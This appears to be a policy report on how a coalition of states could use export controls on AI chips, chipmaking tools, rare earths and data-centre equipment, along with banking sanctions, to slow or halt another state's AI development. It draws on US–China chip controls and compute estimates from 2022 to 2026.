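# Trade sanctions against AI development: export controls on chips, rare earths and industrial goods, and their enforcement through banks

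## What trade sanctions against an AI developer state are

Trade sanctions are restrictions that governments place on commerce with a particular country, company or person, to change what the target does or limit what it can do. Governments have long used them against nuclear programmes and in response to invasions. Sanctions against AI development would withhold what a country needs to train and run large AI systems, above all specialised chips, but also the machines that make chips, the metals that go into both, and the electrical equipment for data centres. In this report, the *developer state* is the state whose AI development others want to slow or stop, and the *sanctioning coalition* is the group of states that act together against it. The developer state could be the United States, China or some third country.

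If a state refuses to stop an AI project that other governments regard as dangerous, they could withhold goods the project needs, though someone would have to enforce the ban. The idea is plausible mainly because AI depends on hardware. An algorithm can be emailed across a border, but *compute*, the processing power available to train and run AI models, comes from expensive machines that have to be built and shipped. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) point out that frontier AI takes thousands of costly, specialised chips, which they think governments could therefore find and monitor.

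### One server, from ore to data centre

No country makes AI servers using only its own ore, machines and factories. Tracing how one server is made shows where countries depend on each other.

In December 2024, China banned exports to the United States of gallium and germanium, which are used in semiconductors and defence systems (Voice of America, *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals*, 2026). The AI supply chain also depends on rare earths, a family of metals that manufacturers use in magnets and polishing compounds. China does 60% of the world's rare-earth mining and 91% of the refining, according to International Energy Agency figures cited in *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (Fitzgerald, 2026). The refining share probably matters more, because ore mined in another country may have to pass through China for refining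 before a factory can use it.

A chip factory, or *fab*, also needs machines that very few companies can make. The Dutch firm ASML sells scanners, which print tiny patterns onto silicon wafers, and the Japanese firm Tokyo Electron sells other tools. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* describes a bill that would put new limits on both companies' sales to China. When a fab in Taiwan buys a Dutch scanner, it sends a very large payment across borders. The scanner then needs maintenance, which a coalition can withhold even after delivery. The same bill would require the toolmakers to get American permission before they service restricted machines. Chipmaking tools are a *chokepoint*, a stage of production that few suppliers control and that is slow to replace.

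The chip first crosses a border as a design, when an American company such as Nvidia sends the files to a fab abroad, often in Taiwan, and pays it to manufacture the chip. A packaging and test firm, or the fab itself, then joins the processor to high-bandwidth memory, stacked chips that feed it data quickly and come mostly from South Korea. This step adds another border crossing and another payment. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) reports that manufacturing capacity, advanced packaging and memory have all struggled to keep up with demand. Governments can intervene at these points too. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) summarises an American rule of November 2026 that requires fabs and packaging firms to have a licence to hand over certain advanced chips if the designer lacks approved or authorised status.

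An assembler puts the packaged chips into a server with storage, networking and cooling, and sells it to the company that runs the data centre. The building needs transformers, switchgear and backup generators, some of which also come from abroad. Operators often borrow to pay for all this. Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026), a law firm's briefing, warns lenders that licensing constraints can delay a project, cut its revenue and reduce the value of the collateral.

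The server may never enter the developer state. An operator can install it in a third country and rent it out over the internet, so that only data crosses the developer state's border. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the office in the US Commerce Department that runs American export controls, described this route when it announced the November rule (BIS 2026).

Sanctions can also target payments. A bank usually makes foreign-currency payments through a *correspondent account*, an account it holds at another bank. A dollar payment between two companies outside the United States therefore normally passes through an American bank, even if the goods never enter the country.

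### The legal instruments

An *export control* is a law that forbids sending listed goods, software or know-how abroad without a government licence. It often also covers *re-export*, which means sending a controlled good on from the first foreign country to another. In October 2022 the Biden administration began requiring licences for certain advanced chips bound for China, and most of today's argument about chips and AI stems from that decision.

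A *licence* is the government's permission for a particular transaction, and officials can grant it more or less readily. In January 2026 BIS moved applications for Nvidia's H200 chip to case-by-case review, subject to security and supply requirements, according to ABC News. The chip needed a licence both before and after the move, but its chances of reaching a Chinese buyer changed. A list of controlled goods alone can therefore mislead readers about how much a country is withholding.

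Controls can also apply to particular buyers. BIS keeps an Entity List of parties that it suspects of illegal activity or of threatening national security, and exporters need a licence to supply them. Some listed companies avoided this restriction by trading through affiliates, and the United States responded in September 2025 with the Affiliates Rule. Kelley Drye's *BIS Extends Suspension Of The Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) explains that the rule would apply the same restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed parties.

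Under an *import ban*, the coalition refuses to buy from the target state. The United States, for instance, stopped importing Russian oil in 2022. For AI, the coalition would refuse to buy AI services from the developer state's companies, which would cut the income that pays for the next model.

An *embargo* bans all trade with a country, or all trade of a particular kind. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that China is in Country Group D:5, the list in US regulations of countries under a US arms embargo. The United States and China still trade on an enormous scale, so knowing that a country is under an embargo isn't enough to tell how isolated it is.

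A *financial sanction* restricts money and property. The US Treasury keeps a list of Specially Designated Nationals. American banks must freeze the assets of those on the list, and Americans may not do business with them or with companies in which they own a stake of 50% or more. The ownership threshold in the Affiliates Rule comes from this older practice.

A *secondary sanction* is a penalty that a state imposes on a firm or bank outside its jurisdiction for dealing with a sanctioned party. Fitzgerald reports that the United States sanctioned two Chinese firms over shipments of Cuban oil, which appears to fit this definition. Secondary sanctions may matter more than the other instruments for a coalition that many countries have not joined, because they give companies in those countries a reason to respect a ban that their own governments never adopted.

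Enforcing export controls requires someone to detect forbidden sales. Licensing officers and customs inspectors rely on what exporters declare, and exporters rely on what buyers tell them. The recent American record is not reassuring. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, testified to two House committees on 1 December 2026. According to Representative Gregory Meeks in WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026), Huang acknowledged that some American AI chips had gone to China against the rules, but did not specifically say he believed they were Nvidia's. Banks might also detect such sales, since a smuggler who can disguise a shipment still has to pay for it.

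### Denial and coercion

Any of these instruments can work by *denial* or by *coercion*. Denial withholds what the development needs, which slows it or makes it impossible, whatever the government wants. Coercion makes the development so costly that the government chooses to stop, although it could continue.

Researchers at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) similarly distinguish export controls, which traditionally apply to all recipients and serve non-proliferation, from trade sanctions, which single out one state or end-user and seek a specific change in its behaviour. They add that the distinction has blurred. The United States first imposed its chip controls to keep its technology out of China's military and to preserve its own lead. The Trump administration has since used export controls as leverage in trade talks. China has used its mineral controls to retaliate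 against American restrictions and tariffs, and to punish Japan for its prime minister's remarks about Taiwan.

An example of this blurring followed the meeting of Presidents Trump and Xi in South Korea in late October 2025. China paused its newest rare-earth controls for a year, as The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* reports, and in November the United States suspended the Affiliates Rule for a year. On 9 November 2026 China extended its pause to 10 January 2027, and BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the American suspension to the same day. The BIS notice does not mention a bargain, but the matching dates suggest that the Affiliates Rule, which was designed to deny access to goods, is now used in bargaining.

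The trade a coalition can usefully restrict depends on whether its aim is denial or coercion. Denial works only with goods that the AI project needs and cannot soon replace. Coercion can use anything the government or its public would miss, including goods unrelated to AI. Losing an export market for cars, for example, might be enough.

Blocking a state's purchases and coercing its government also differ in which compute they can affect. Suppose a state buys 80% of its new compute abroad, and a ban stops three quarters of those purchases. The state then adds 60% less compute each year than it otherwise would have, but everything it installed before the ban keeps running. Coercion could in principle affect that older compute too, because a government that decides to stop can switch it off.

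Sanctions meant to coerce can work only if the target believes that complying will end them, so the coalition must be willing to lift them. When the aim is instead to deny the target the goods its project needs, the coalition has to worry that a member will drop the ban in exchange for an unrelated concession while the project is still under way.

### A lead or a halt

Proposals to use such measures against AI development itself come mostly from people who want it to stop. Scher and colleagues propose a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would control exports of AI chips and the inputs for making them. MIRI's *Summary* adds sanctions and asset restrictions to prevent other states from developing superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. MIRI says a coalition that controls advanced chips, fabs and cloud access could enforce the ban without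 worldwide membership. Under another proposal, middle powers would begin without either superpower and raise the penalties step by step, up to full economic isolation. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) also propose chip controls, but against terrorists and small pariah states. They rely on threats of sabotage to restrain the great powers and do not seek a general halt. Current American controls have a different purpose from all of these. BIS describes the United States as the global leader in AI and says it wants the world to adopt American products, so long as nobody uses them to threaten US national security.

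A competitive control is meant to preserve one country's lead over another. It is compatible with rapid development at home, and it can allow the rival to buy good chips as long as they are older ones. In December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25% of the proceeds going to the United States. The permission did not cover Blackwell chips, which are one generation newer. People in Washington have argued both for and against the decision as a way to keep the American lead.

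Selling H200 chips to the developer state seems hard to defend if the sanctions are meant to halt AI development. Such sanctions enforce a ceiling on training, and an H200 adds to what the state can train no matter how much better Nvidia's latest chip is. The MIRI draft sets the ceiling at 10<sup>24</sup> floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps of a training run, and applies it to the coalition's own members too. The American controls are good evidence of how licensing, smuggling and substitution work in practice, but much weaker evidence of whether a government would give up an AI project under pressure, because Washington has not made ending Chinese AI development the condition for lifting them.

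### From October 2022 to December 2026

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | The United States requires licences for certain advanced chips bound for China | ABC News |
| 2023 | China begins to add critical materials and processing technology to its export controls | SIPRI |
| December 2024 | China bans exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States | Voice of America |
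| April 2025 | China puts seven rare earths under export control | Voice of America |
| September 2025 | BIS publishes the Affiliates Rule | BIS |
| October 2025 | China widens its rare-earth controls | The Straits Times |
| November 2025 | China pauses the wider controls for a year, and the United States suspends the Affiliates Rule | The Straits Times; BIS |
| December 2025 | Trump announces that Nvidia may sell H200 chips to approved Chinese customers | ABC News |
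| January 2026 | BIS moves H200 applications to case-by-case review | ABC News |
| 9 November 2026 | Both governments extend their suspensions to 10 January 2027 | The Straits Times; BIS |
| 19 November 2026 | The American rule on remote access to chips takes effect | Morrison Foerster |
| 24 November 2026 | China extends the suspension of its gallium, germanium and antimony ban to 27 January 2027 | Voice of America |
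| 3 December 2026 | Three bills on chips, chip tracking and chip-making tools clear the last committee chairman for inclusion in the US defence bill | Eastland |

The three bills are not yet law. Congress still has to pass the defence package, though it has passed one every year for half a century, and Eastland notes that the White House usually lobbies for final changes at about this stage. The two suspensions and the wider trade truce between Washington and Beijing all expire on 10 January 2027.

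## How cutting off chips limits AI development

Because a ban on chip exports leaves installed chips running, its effect depends on what else adds to a developer state's compute or takes away from it. An account of one year looks like this:

*next year's compute = this year's compute − retired chips + licensed imports + domestic output + smuggled chips + newly rented capacity*

An export control directly affects only licensed imports. When those fall, companies have more reason to smuggle chips or rent them abroad, which can replace part of the lost supply. Chips also burn out and operators scrap old ones, which helps the coalition, but this is slow. If a fifth of the installed chips failed every year (an invented rate), about half would still be working after three years.

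*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the Chinese politics and technology newsletter ChinaTalk, covers most of this account for China up to roughly the end of 2025. It measures compute in *H100-equivalents*, where a chip's value is its peak speed on 8-bit numbers divided by that of Nvidia's H100.

| Source of compute | Median estimate, in H100-equivalents | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
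| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Domestic chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Capacity rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 million to 4.8 million |

The total of 2.8 million is about 14% of the 20 million H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk takes as the world's stock. It does not subtract chips that have failed, so it is too high by however many have. The figures for smuggled and rented chips are the weakest. *Diversion and resale* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI, gives a median estimate of 660,000 for smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (2026) gives a range of 670,000 to 9 million for the rented figure. Nick Corvino, writing for ChinaTalk, estimated how much compute China's AI companies would need for their workloads and also arrived at 2.8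 million. He acknowledges that both counts may be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out.

If a coalition had stopped all chip imports and ended all leases at once at the end of 2025, China would have lost the million H100-equivalents it rented and kept about 1.8 million. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had 1.7 million at that time. This comparison somewhat overstates China's position, because its chips belong to many competing companies and many are poorly suited to training. But a government that wanted one large AI project could requisition them, and the later a ban starts, the more chips there are to requisition.

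Cutting off chips would be much less effective against the United States than against China, because American cloud companies already hold around 16 million of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents, according to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* A coalition could perhaps shut down the hardware located in other countries. The rest would keep working under any embargo, and it would take years of attrition before the US shortage resembled China's.

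### How the rules measure a chip

Officials who license chips need a number that separates the ones they want to withhold from the ones in ordinary computers. The American rules use *total processing performance* (TPP). Del Sozzo and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, give the formula:

*TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply–accumulate operations per second) × (bit length of the operation)*

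Neural networks mostly perform multiply–accumulate operations, which multiply two numbers and add the result to a running total. Each counts as two operations, hence the 2 in the formula. Nvidia rates the H100 at about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, a figure that already counts the multiplication and the addition separately. Its TPP is therefore 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. At 16 bits the chip does half as many operations on numbers twice as long, so its TPP hardly changes. If a chip's TPP differs between bit lengths, the highest value counts. The speeds are for dense data, so manufacturers' figures for skipping zeros don't count.

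The rules also use *performance density*, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip. Otherwise a designer could split a powerful chip into several weaker ones and sell them together. A chip with a TPP of 2,000 and an area of 300 square millimetres has a density of about 6.7, which is above the 5.92 threshold at which smaller chips enter the strictest American category.

Neither number measures memory. During *inference*, the running of a finished model, much of the time goes to reading from memory, so a chip with modest arithmetic speed but fast memory, such as one Nvidia built for China, can be very good at it.

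### From the A100 to the H200

The October 2022 rule covered only chips that had a TPP of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more, so Nvidia could avoid it by getting below either threshold. It slowed the connections on its A100 and H100, left the arithmetic speed that matters for AI almost unchanged, and sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese customers bought about 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s before BIS extended the rule to cover them in October 2023.

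By January 2025 the strictest category covered every chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, regardless of how fast its connections to other chips were, and chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more if their performance density was high enough. A second category started at 2,400 for chips with lower performance density. Nvidia responded with the H20, which has about 15% of the H200's arithmetic speed. Since the H200 has the same TPP as the H100, the H20's TPP is just under 2,400. The H20 has unusually fast memory, and according to ChinaTalk it arguably beats the H100 at inference. China had bought about 1.5 million H20s by April 2025. These amount to only 224,000 H100-equivalents, though the figure would be higher if it properly accounted for inference.

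BIS then required a licence for the H20 in April 2025. Washington lifted the restriction in July, but Beijing told Chinese companies to stop buying Nvidia's chips, citing security. The Decoder's *Nvidia's H20 AI chips for China stuck in limbo after Beijing ban* reported that 700,000 H20s meant for China were sitting idle.

In December 2025 Trump allowed sales of the H200, a much more powerful chip than the H20. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials now consider applications case by case if the chip has a total processing performance below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 and AMD's MI325X meet both limits. Sales of more powerful chips, and sales to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, still face a presumption of denial.

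The rule also caps a seller's shipments of a product to China and Macau at half of what it has shipped to customers for use in the United States, so a company that had shipped a million H200s at home could send at most 500,000. The seller must certify that American customers will not wait longer for their orders, and the buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. An independent American laboratory must test samples from every shipment before it leaves for China.

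This testing also lets Washington collect its 25%. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so the chips have to enter the United States to reach the laboratory. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* reports that the United States charges a 25% tariff on them when they enter. The law firm Morgan Lewis' briefing *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) notes that the tariff uses the same performance thresholds as the licensing rule.

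On paper, this was a very large relaxation. The B300, the best Nvidia chip on sale in the United States, had 23.6 times the TPP of the H20, but Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that it has only 3.54 times that of the H200. The gap would also have been 3.54 times under the leaky rule of October 2022. Chinese buyers would get about twice as much TPP per dollar as with the H20.

### How many H200s arrived

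Very few H200s had reached mainland China by late 2026, and for most of the year the main obstacle was the Chinese government. By 11 May, BIS had approved the sale of 879,868 H200s and MI325Xs to companies with Chinese ties, out of more than 3.4 million requested, according to a congressional report described in Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). Delivering all the approved chips would have increased the computing power in China by nearly half. Three days later, Khaleej Times' *US clears Nvidia's H200 chip sales to 10 China firms* (2026) reported that no H200s had arrived. In July, the American official in charge of export controls told Congress that exports so far had been "minimal" (AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026)).

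The first sizeable deliveries came in the summer. Tom's Hardware's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* reports that TikTok's owner, ByteDance, and Tencent each received about 10,000 chips. China's planning ministry was approving each purchase separately. By the autumn, several large internet companies had about 10,000 each, and some 600,000 more were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter China, according to unnamed sources in CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. On 17 November, Nvidia told investors that it had stopped shipping its licensed chips to China, but gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*.

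If "several" means five, roughly 50,000 H200s had arrived openly, which is less than 2% of China's estimated stock. An unknown number came through intermediaries.

The Hong Kong figure of 600,000 chips may be too high. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China for the quarter that ended on 25 October, which would be only $4,000 a chip. The server prices that CNA gives work out to roughly $37,000 a chip a year earlier, although that includes the rest of the server and the dealer's margin. At that price, $2.4 billion buys about 65,000 chips. Nvidia may not yet have booked most of the stockpile as sold, or the sources may have overcounted.

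China still seems to need the chips that Beijing has refused. An eight-chip H200 server cost about $900,000 on the unofficial market in October, three times its price a year before. According to a leaked transcript, the founder of DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, told investors that he had wanted 200,000 Huawei chips to train a frontier model and received 16,000. DeepSeek has not confirmed the transcript. Tom's Hardware also reports that DeepSeek repeatedly failed to train a model on Huawei hardware and went back to Nvidia. The most likely explanation is that Beijing accepts a shortage now to give its own chipmakers a market. A developer state that expected sanctions might well do the same.

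Limits that apply to each chip separately also don't stop buyers from ordering large numbers of weaker chips. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than three million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, worth over $35 billion at list price, and the American rules allow the sale because each card is weak enough. A coalition trying to stop an AI project would need to limit the total sold as well.

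### How long a cut-off delays a state

A developer can train a more capable model by using more chips or by using better algorithms, which get the same result from fewer operations. *Effective compute* is the amount of compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Suppose frontier developers' compute grows fivefold a year and algorithms become three times as efficient each year for everyone. After one year, frontier developers have 5 × 3 = 15 times the effective compute they started with.

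Now take a state that started level with them but cannot add any chips. It has only the algorithms, so after *t* years its effective compute has grown by a factor of 3<sup>*t*</sup>. It catches up with the frontier's one-year mark when 3<sup>*t*</sup> = 15, which gives

*t* = ln 15 / ln 3 ≈ 2.5 years.

The state arrives about a year and a half late. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, a 30-fold improvement takes ln 30 / ln 6, or about 1.9 years, and the state is only eleven months late. Faster algorithmic progress shortens the delay because the state benefits from it too.

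| Growth of frontier compute per year | Growth of the state's compute per year | Algorithmic improvement per year | Time to match one year of frontier progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5× | none | 3× | 2.5 years |
| 5× | none | 6× | 1.9 years |
| 4× | none | 3× | 2.3 years |
| 5× | 2× | 3× | 1.5 years |

All of these growth rates are assumptions. For frontier compute, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI went from 103,000 H100-equivalents in 2023 to 386,000 in 2024 and 1.7 million in 2025, a little over fourfold a year. OpenAI spent a smaller share of its compute on research in 2025 than in 2024, so its research compute grew more slowly than the total. Fivefold may therefore be too high for a single company, so the table includes a row for fourfold growth.

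The threefold and sixfold rates for algorithms are much less certain than counts of chips, because researchers have to infer algorithmic progress from how much less compute a newer model needs to match an older model's score. Some developers probably also benefit less than others, because companies keep their best methods secret and finding new ones takes experiments that need chips. If the state's algorithms improve more slowly because its researchers have fewer chips for experiments, the delay is longer than the table shows.

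The last row matters most for enforcement because it shows that a ban can lose most of its effect without failing completely. A state that doubles its compute each year, through its own factories, smuggling and leases, cuts its delay from eighteen months to about six, even though it still adds chips far more slowly than the frontier.

The state can also pool the chips of several companies. If this quadrupled the compute behind one project, the gain would equal about fifteen months of algorithmic progress at a rate of threefold a year. The state could do this only once, though, while a continuing ban would put it further behind each year. At the rates in the first row, it would need almost five years to match two years of frontier progress.

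All this assumes that other countries are racing ahead. If the coalition has stopped its own AI development, the developer state has no advancing frontier to catch up with, and what matters is how soon it reaches some dangerous level. Suppose that level requires 100 times today's effective compute. A state whose effective compute grows fifteenfold a year, the full frontier rate, gets there in 1.7 years. With no new chips, it takes 4.2 years if algorithmic progress is threefold a year and 2.6 years if it is sixfold. The threshold of 100 is arbitrary, but others give the same pattern. Cutting off chips delays the project by a few years but can't stop it while algorithms keep improving.

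### How far behind the models are

If American controls had frozen Chinese compute in October 2022, with both countries starting level, the calculation with threefold algorithmic progress would put Chinese developers about two years behind by May 2026, but the measured gaps are much smaller.

On Epoch AI's index of general capability, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute put the lag on cyber tasks at four to seven months. The gap was about seven months on a furniture assembly test in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. These comparisons are between open and closed models, which correspond only roughly to Chinese and American models.

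The real gap is probably wider than Epoch's figure. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares public tests with private ones, whose questions developers cannot have seen, and finds that the gap is almost twice as wide on the private tests. Doubling Epoch's figure gives eight months, which is still far short of two years. Eight months may also be too high, because the outside companies that run open models for such tests may run them badly.

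China's small lag in AI is weak evidence that the controls don't work, partly because China kept adding compute under them. Its stock of 2.8 million H100-equivalents includes about 900,000 in foreign chips that it bought legally or smuggled in, and excludes any chips it rents. Because the controls were leaky, we can infer little from the small lag about how far behind China would be under tight ones.

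The controls also started to matter late. In the year before October 2023, Chinese companies bought 116,000 H800s, each with the arithmetic speed of an H100. OpenAI's stock at the end of 2023 was equivalent to about 103,000 H100s. Chinese developers were not very short of compute by the standards of the time, and they kept those chips. By the end of 2025 OpenAI had about sixteen times as much compute, and the lack of new imports becomes severe only at that scale. If the calculation is roughly right, the lag should widen over the next few years unless imports or domestic output recover. Epoch AI expects Huawei's planned chips to leave the gap open for the rest of this decade. A lag that stayed at four months through 2028 despite tight controls would be strong evidence against the calculation.

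A developer can also train its model on the answers of a stronger one, a method called *distillation*, and get some of the benefit of the stronger model's training without paying for it. This keeps followers close to the leaders for as long as the leaders offer their models to the public. Distillation would help a developer state much less if that state were itself in the lead, or if the coalition facing it had stopped building better models. In those cases, today's short lags between followers and leaders probably understate what a chip ban could achieve.

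Finally, the lag between countries' best models doesn't measure how many people and companies each country can serve. A state could keep within months of the frontier on tests and still have only enough compute to run its best model for a fraction of the users who want it. Chinese officials reportedly want companies to save their H200s for training and use domestic chips for inference, which makes sense if compute is scarce.

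### The efficiency objection

Many critics think chips are becoming the wrong thing to control. *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), from the London think tank Chatham House, argues that developers increasingly improve their models through better algorithms and design, which requires less computing power. Its main example is DeepSeek, which released a very competitive model while spending far less than its American rivals. It adds that smuggling is widespread, and that countries also compete over how quickly their businesses adopt AI, for which smaller models are often good enough.

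DeepSeek is a weaker example than it looks of what an efficient developer can do without good chips. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, it reportedly relied on a few thousand H800s, which Nvidia designed to stay below the first rule's threshold. Its engineers found clever ways around the slow connections, but the chips had nearly everything else that makes an H100 useful. The episode is better evidence that a badly drafted threshold lets useful chips through. The leaked account of DeepSeek's shortage also suggests that its founder would not claim he could manage without good chips. Chatham House itself accepts that the controls limit the compute of Chinese companies.

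Better algorithms multiply what chips can do. If two states use the same algorithms and one has five times the compute, it has five times the effective compute, however efficient the algorithms become. Efficiency gains that everybody shares therefore don't weaken the case for controls very much for a government that wants to preserve a lead.

Improvements in algorithms are a serious problem for a coalition that wants to keep a state's AI below a fixed level of capability. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, then after three years a training run at the MIRI draft treaty's ceiling of 10<sup>24</sup> operations would accomplish what takes 27 times as many operations today. If they became six times as efficient each year, the figure would be 216. The coalition would have to keep lowering the ceiling or slow research on algorithms too. Chatham House makes its argument about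 American competition with China, but the argument is stronger against proposals for a halt.

*If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026), from the Washington think tank Brookings, makes a different argument against strict controls. It grants that a blockade might have made sense if superintelligence were close and only the best American chips could produce it. But it argues that AI progress has levelled off, that models are becoming interchangeable, and that China's Zhipu has built a good coding model entirely on Chinese chips. Under these conditions, it argues, strict controls mostly shut American companies out of the world's largest chip market and leave it to Chinese competitors.

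Brookings claimed in February 2026 that progress had levelled off, which was doubtful then and looks more doubtful now. Epoch AI put open models four months behind the best closed ones, a gap of eight points on its index, or about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. If that is right, the best closed models had gained those eight points in about four months. The market argument has also weakened, since Washington permitted H200 sales and Beijing held most of the chips at the border. Brookings is right that the case for strict controls depends on how dangerous the next models will be, but a coalition that imposed sanctions to stop an AI project would presumably have settled that question already.

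The critics have some historical support. Del Sozzo and colleagues note that Britain restricted exports of textile machinery and know-how during the first industrial revolution and completely failed to keep the technology from rivals in Europe and the United States. Chip controls could well fail over decades too, which is a good reason not to rely on them for permanent safety. But a delay of two or three years could still be worthwhile if governments used it to negotiate.

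Chatham House proposes limiting the compute available for training, restricting who may send what queries to advanced models, and checking the identity of cloud customers, rather than relying on chip export controls alone. A state would find it harder to get around all three measures than around one. This seems a clear improvement against a state that rents its compute or depends on foreign models. But a state that trains its own model in its own data centres doesn't need a foreign cloud account or permission to query anyone's system. Only the limits on training compute would affect it, and if its government refuses to accept them, the coalition must again rely on controlling the supply of chips.

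## Chip-making equipment, memory and other industrial goods

A state that cannot buy AI chips can try to make its own. If it succeeds, an embargo on finished chips becomes much less effective, so a coalition would also have to withhold the machines and materials that chip factories use. *Pax Silica*, an analysis by the Spanish think tank Elcano Royal Institute, counts more than 50 points in the chip supply chain where one region controls over 65% of the world market. Probably only a few of these are useful for sanctions, because a large market share gives little leverage over a state that could start its own production in a year.

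### What a chip factory has to import

Scanners like ASML's, also called lithography machines, use light to print patterns, and shorter wavelengths can print finer ones. Kwang and Lee's *Can China's chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?* describes the main types. Deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines commonly use 193-nanometre light. Immersion DUV machines add a thin layer of purified water between the lens and the wafer, which focuses the same light more sharply. Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5-nanometre light.

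According to TrendForce (2026), a market research firm, an immersion machine can print chips of the 28-nanometre class in one exposure. These class names label generations of chips and no longer refer to a physical dimension. To reach the 7-nanometre class, a factory has to expose the same layer several times. Each exposure must line up with the last, and small errors ruin chips. EUV machines need fewer steps.

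EUV light is very hard to produce and handle. An EUV machine fires a laser at tiny drops of molten metal, which turn into a plasma hot enough to emit the light. Air and glass absorb it, so it has to travel through a vacuum and bounce off mirrors. Only ASML sells these machines. AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* reports that ASML took decades to develop them, that each contains more than 100,000 components, and that the company relies on 5,100 suppliers. No other company has entered the market, probably because it would have to rebuild most of that network to compete for sales of a few dozen machines a year.

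ASML also has almost 99% of the market for immersion machines, according to bin.ua's *Конкурент ASML*, a Ukrainian summary of reporting by the technology news site The Information. The Japanese firm Nikon makes the rest.

Once the pattern is on the wafer, other machines deposit thin films, etch away the unwanted parts and inspect the result. Three American companies, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, dominate this business along with Japan's Tokyo Electron. Chinese companies already make many etching and deposition tools, so a state like China could probably replace the common imported ones within a few years.

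Engineers lay out chips with design software, mostly from the American companies Synopsys and Cadence and from Germany's Siemens, whose chip software business is largely American. A state cut off from this software can keep using the copies it has, but it loses updates and support for new manufacturing processes. In an article summarised by TrendForce, Chinese chip executives named design software, silicon wafers and manufacturing equipment as three areas where the United States has tried to contain China.

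Factories also use up materials every day, the best known being *photoresist*, the light-sensitive coating that takes the pattern. Japanese companies make most of the advanced grades. Photoresist spoils within months, so a state cannot stockpile it for long. In 2019 Japan restricted exports of photoresist and other chip-making chemicals to South Korea. South Korea responded by building up its own suppliers, according to *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* (Liu, 2026). Liu also notes that Germany and South Korea purified about 69% of China's silicon, even though China produces the most raw silicon.

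SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all high-bandwidth memory. It consists of stacked chips joined by thousands of vertical connections. A country that already makes ordinary memory has a head start, but its manufacturers still have to learn to thin, drill and bond the chips without ruining the stack.

*Advanced packaging* joins this memory to the processor on a base with very fine wiring. Taiwan's TSMC does most of this work for AI chips. China already has a large industry for ordinary packaging and testing, and Huawei, its leading designer of AI chips, uses advanced packaging and stacking to compensate for its older manufacturing processes. Packaging therefore seems to offer little leverage against China.

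The machines also need spare parts and visits from the manufacturer's engineers. A factory's output would start to fall if its scanners went without maintenance, so a coalition could reduce existing production by withholding servicing. Tom's Hardware notes that ASML machines already in China produce every advanced chip the country makes. The speed at which output would fall is hard to estimate because factories can stockpile parts or strip some machines to repair others.

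### What a data centre has to import

Data centres need transformers, power plants, cooling systems and optical links, and buyers now wait years for some of this equipment. A long wait alone doesn't make a product a chokepoint, because it often means only that existing factories are full. A state can shorten the wait by paying more, building another factory or accepting a worse product.

Buyers wait a long time for large power transformers because manufacturers build each one to order. Germany, Japan, South Korea and China all make them, so an embargo that China did not join would probably do little more than cause delays. An embargo against China would achieve almost nothing because China makes its own.

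Heavy gas turbines are closer to a chokepoint. GE Vernova in the United States, Siemens Energy in Germany and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries in Japan make most of them, and a newcomer would need many years to match their best models. But a data centre doesn't need the best turbine, and can run on smaller turbines, gas engines, coal power, or solar panels with batteries. These alternatives cost more or take up more land, which would hardly deter a government that regarded AI as vital. Cooling equipment comes from so many countries that withholding it seems pointless.

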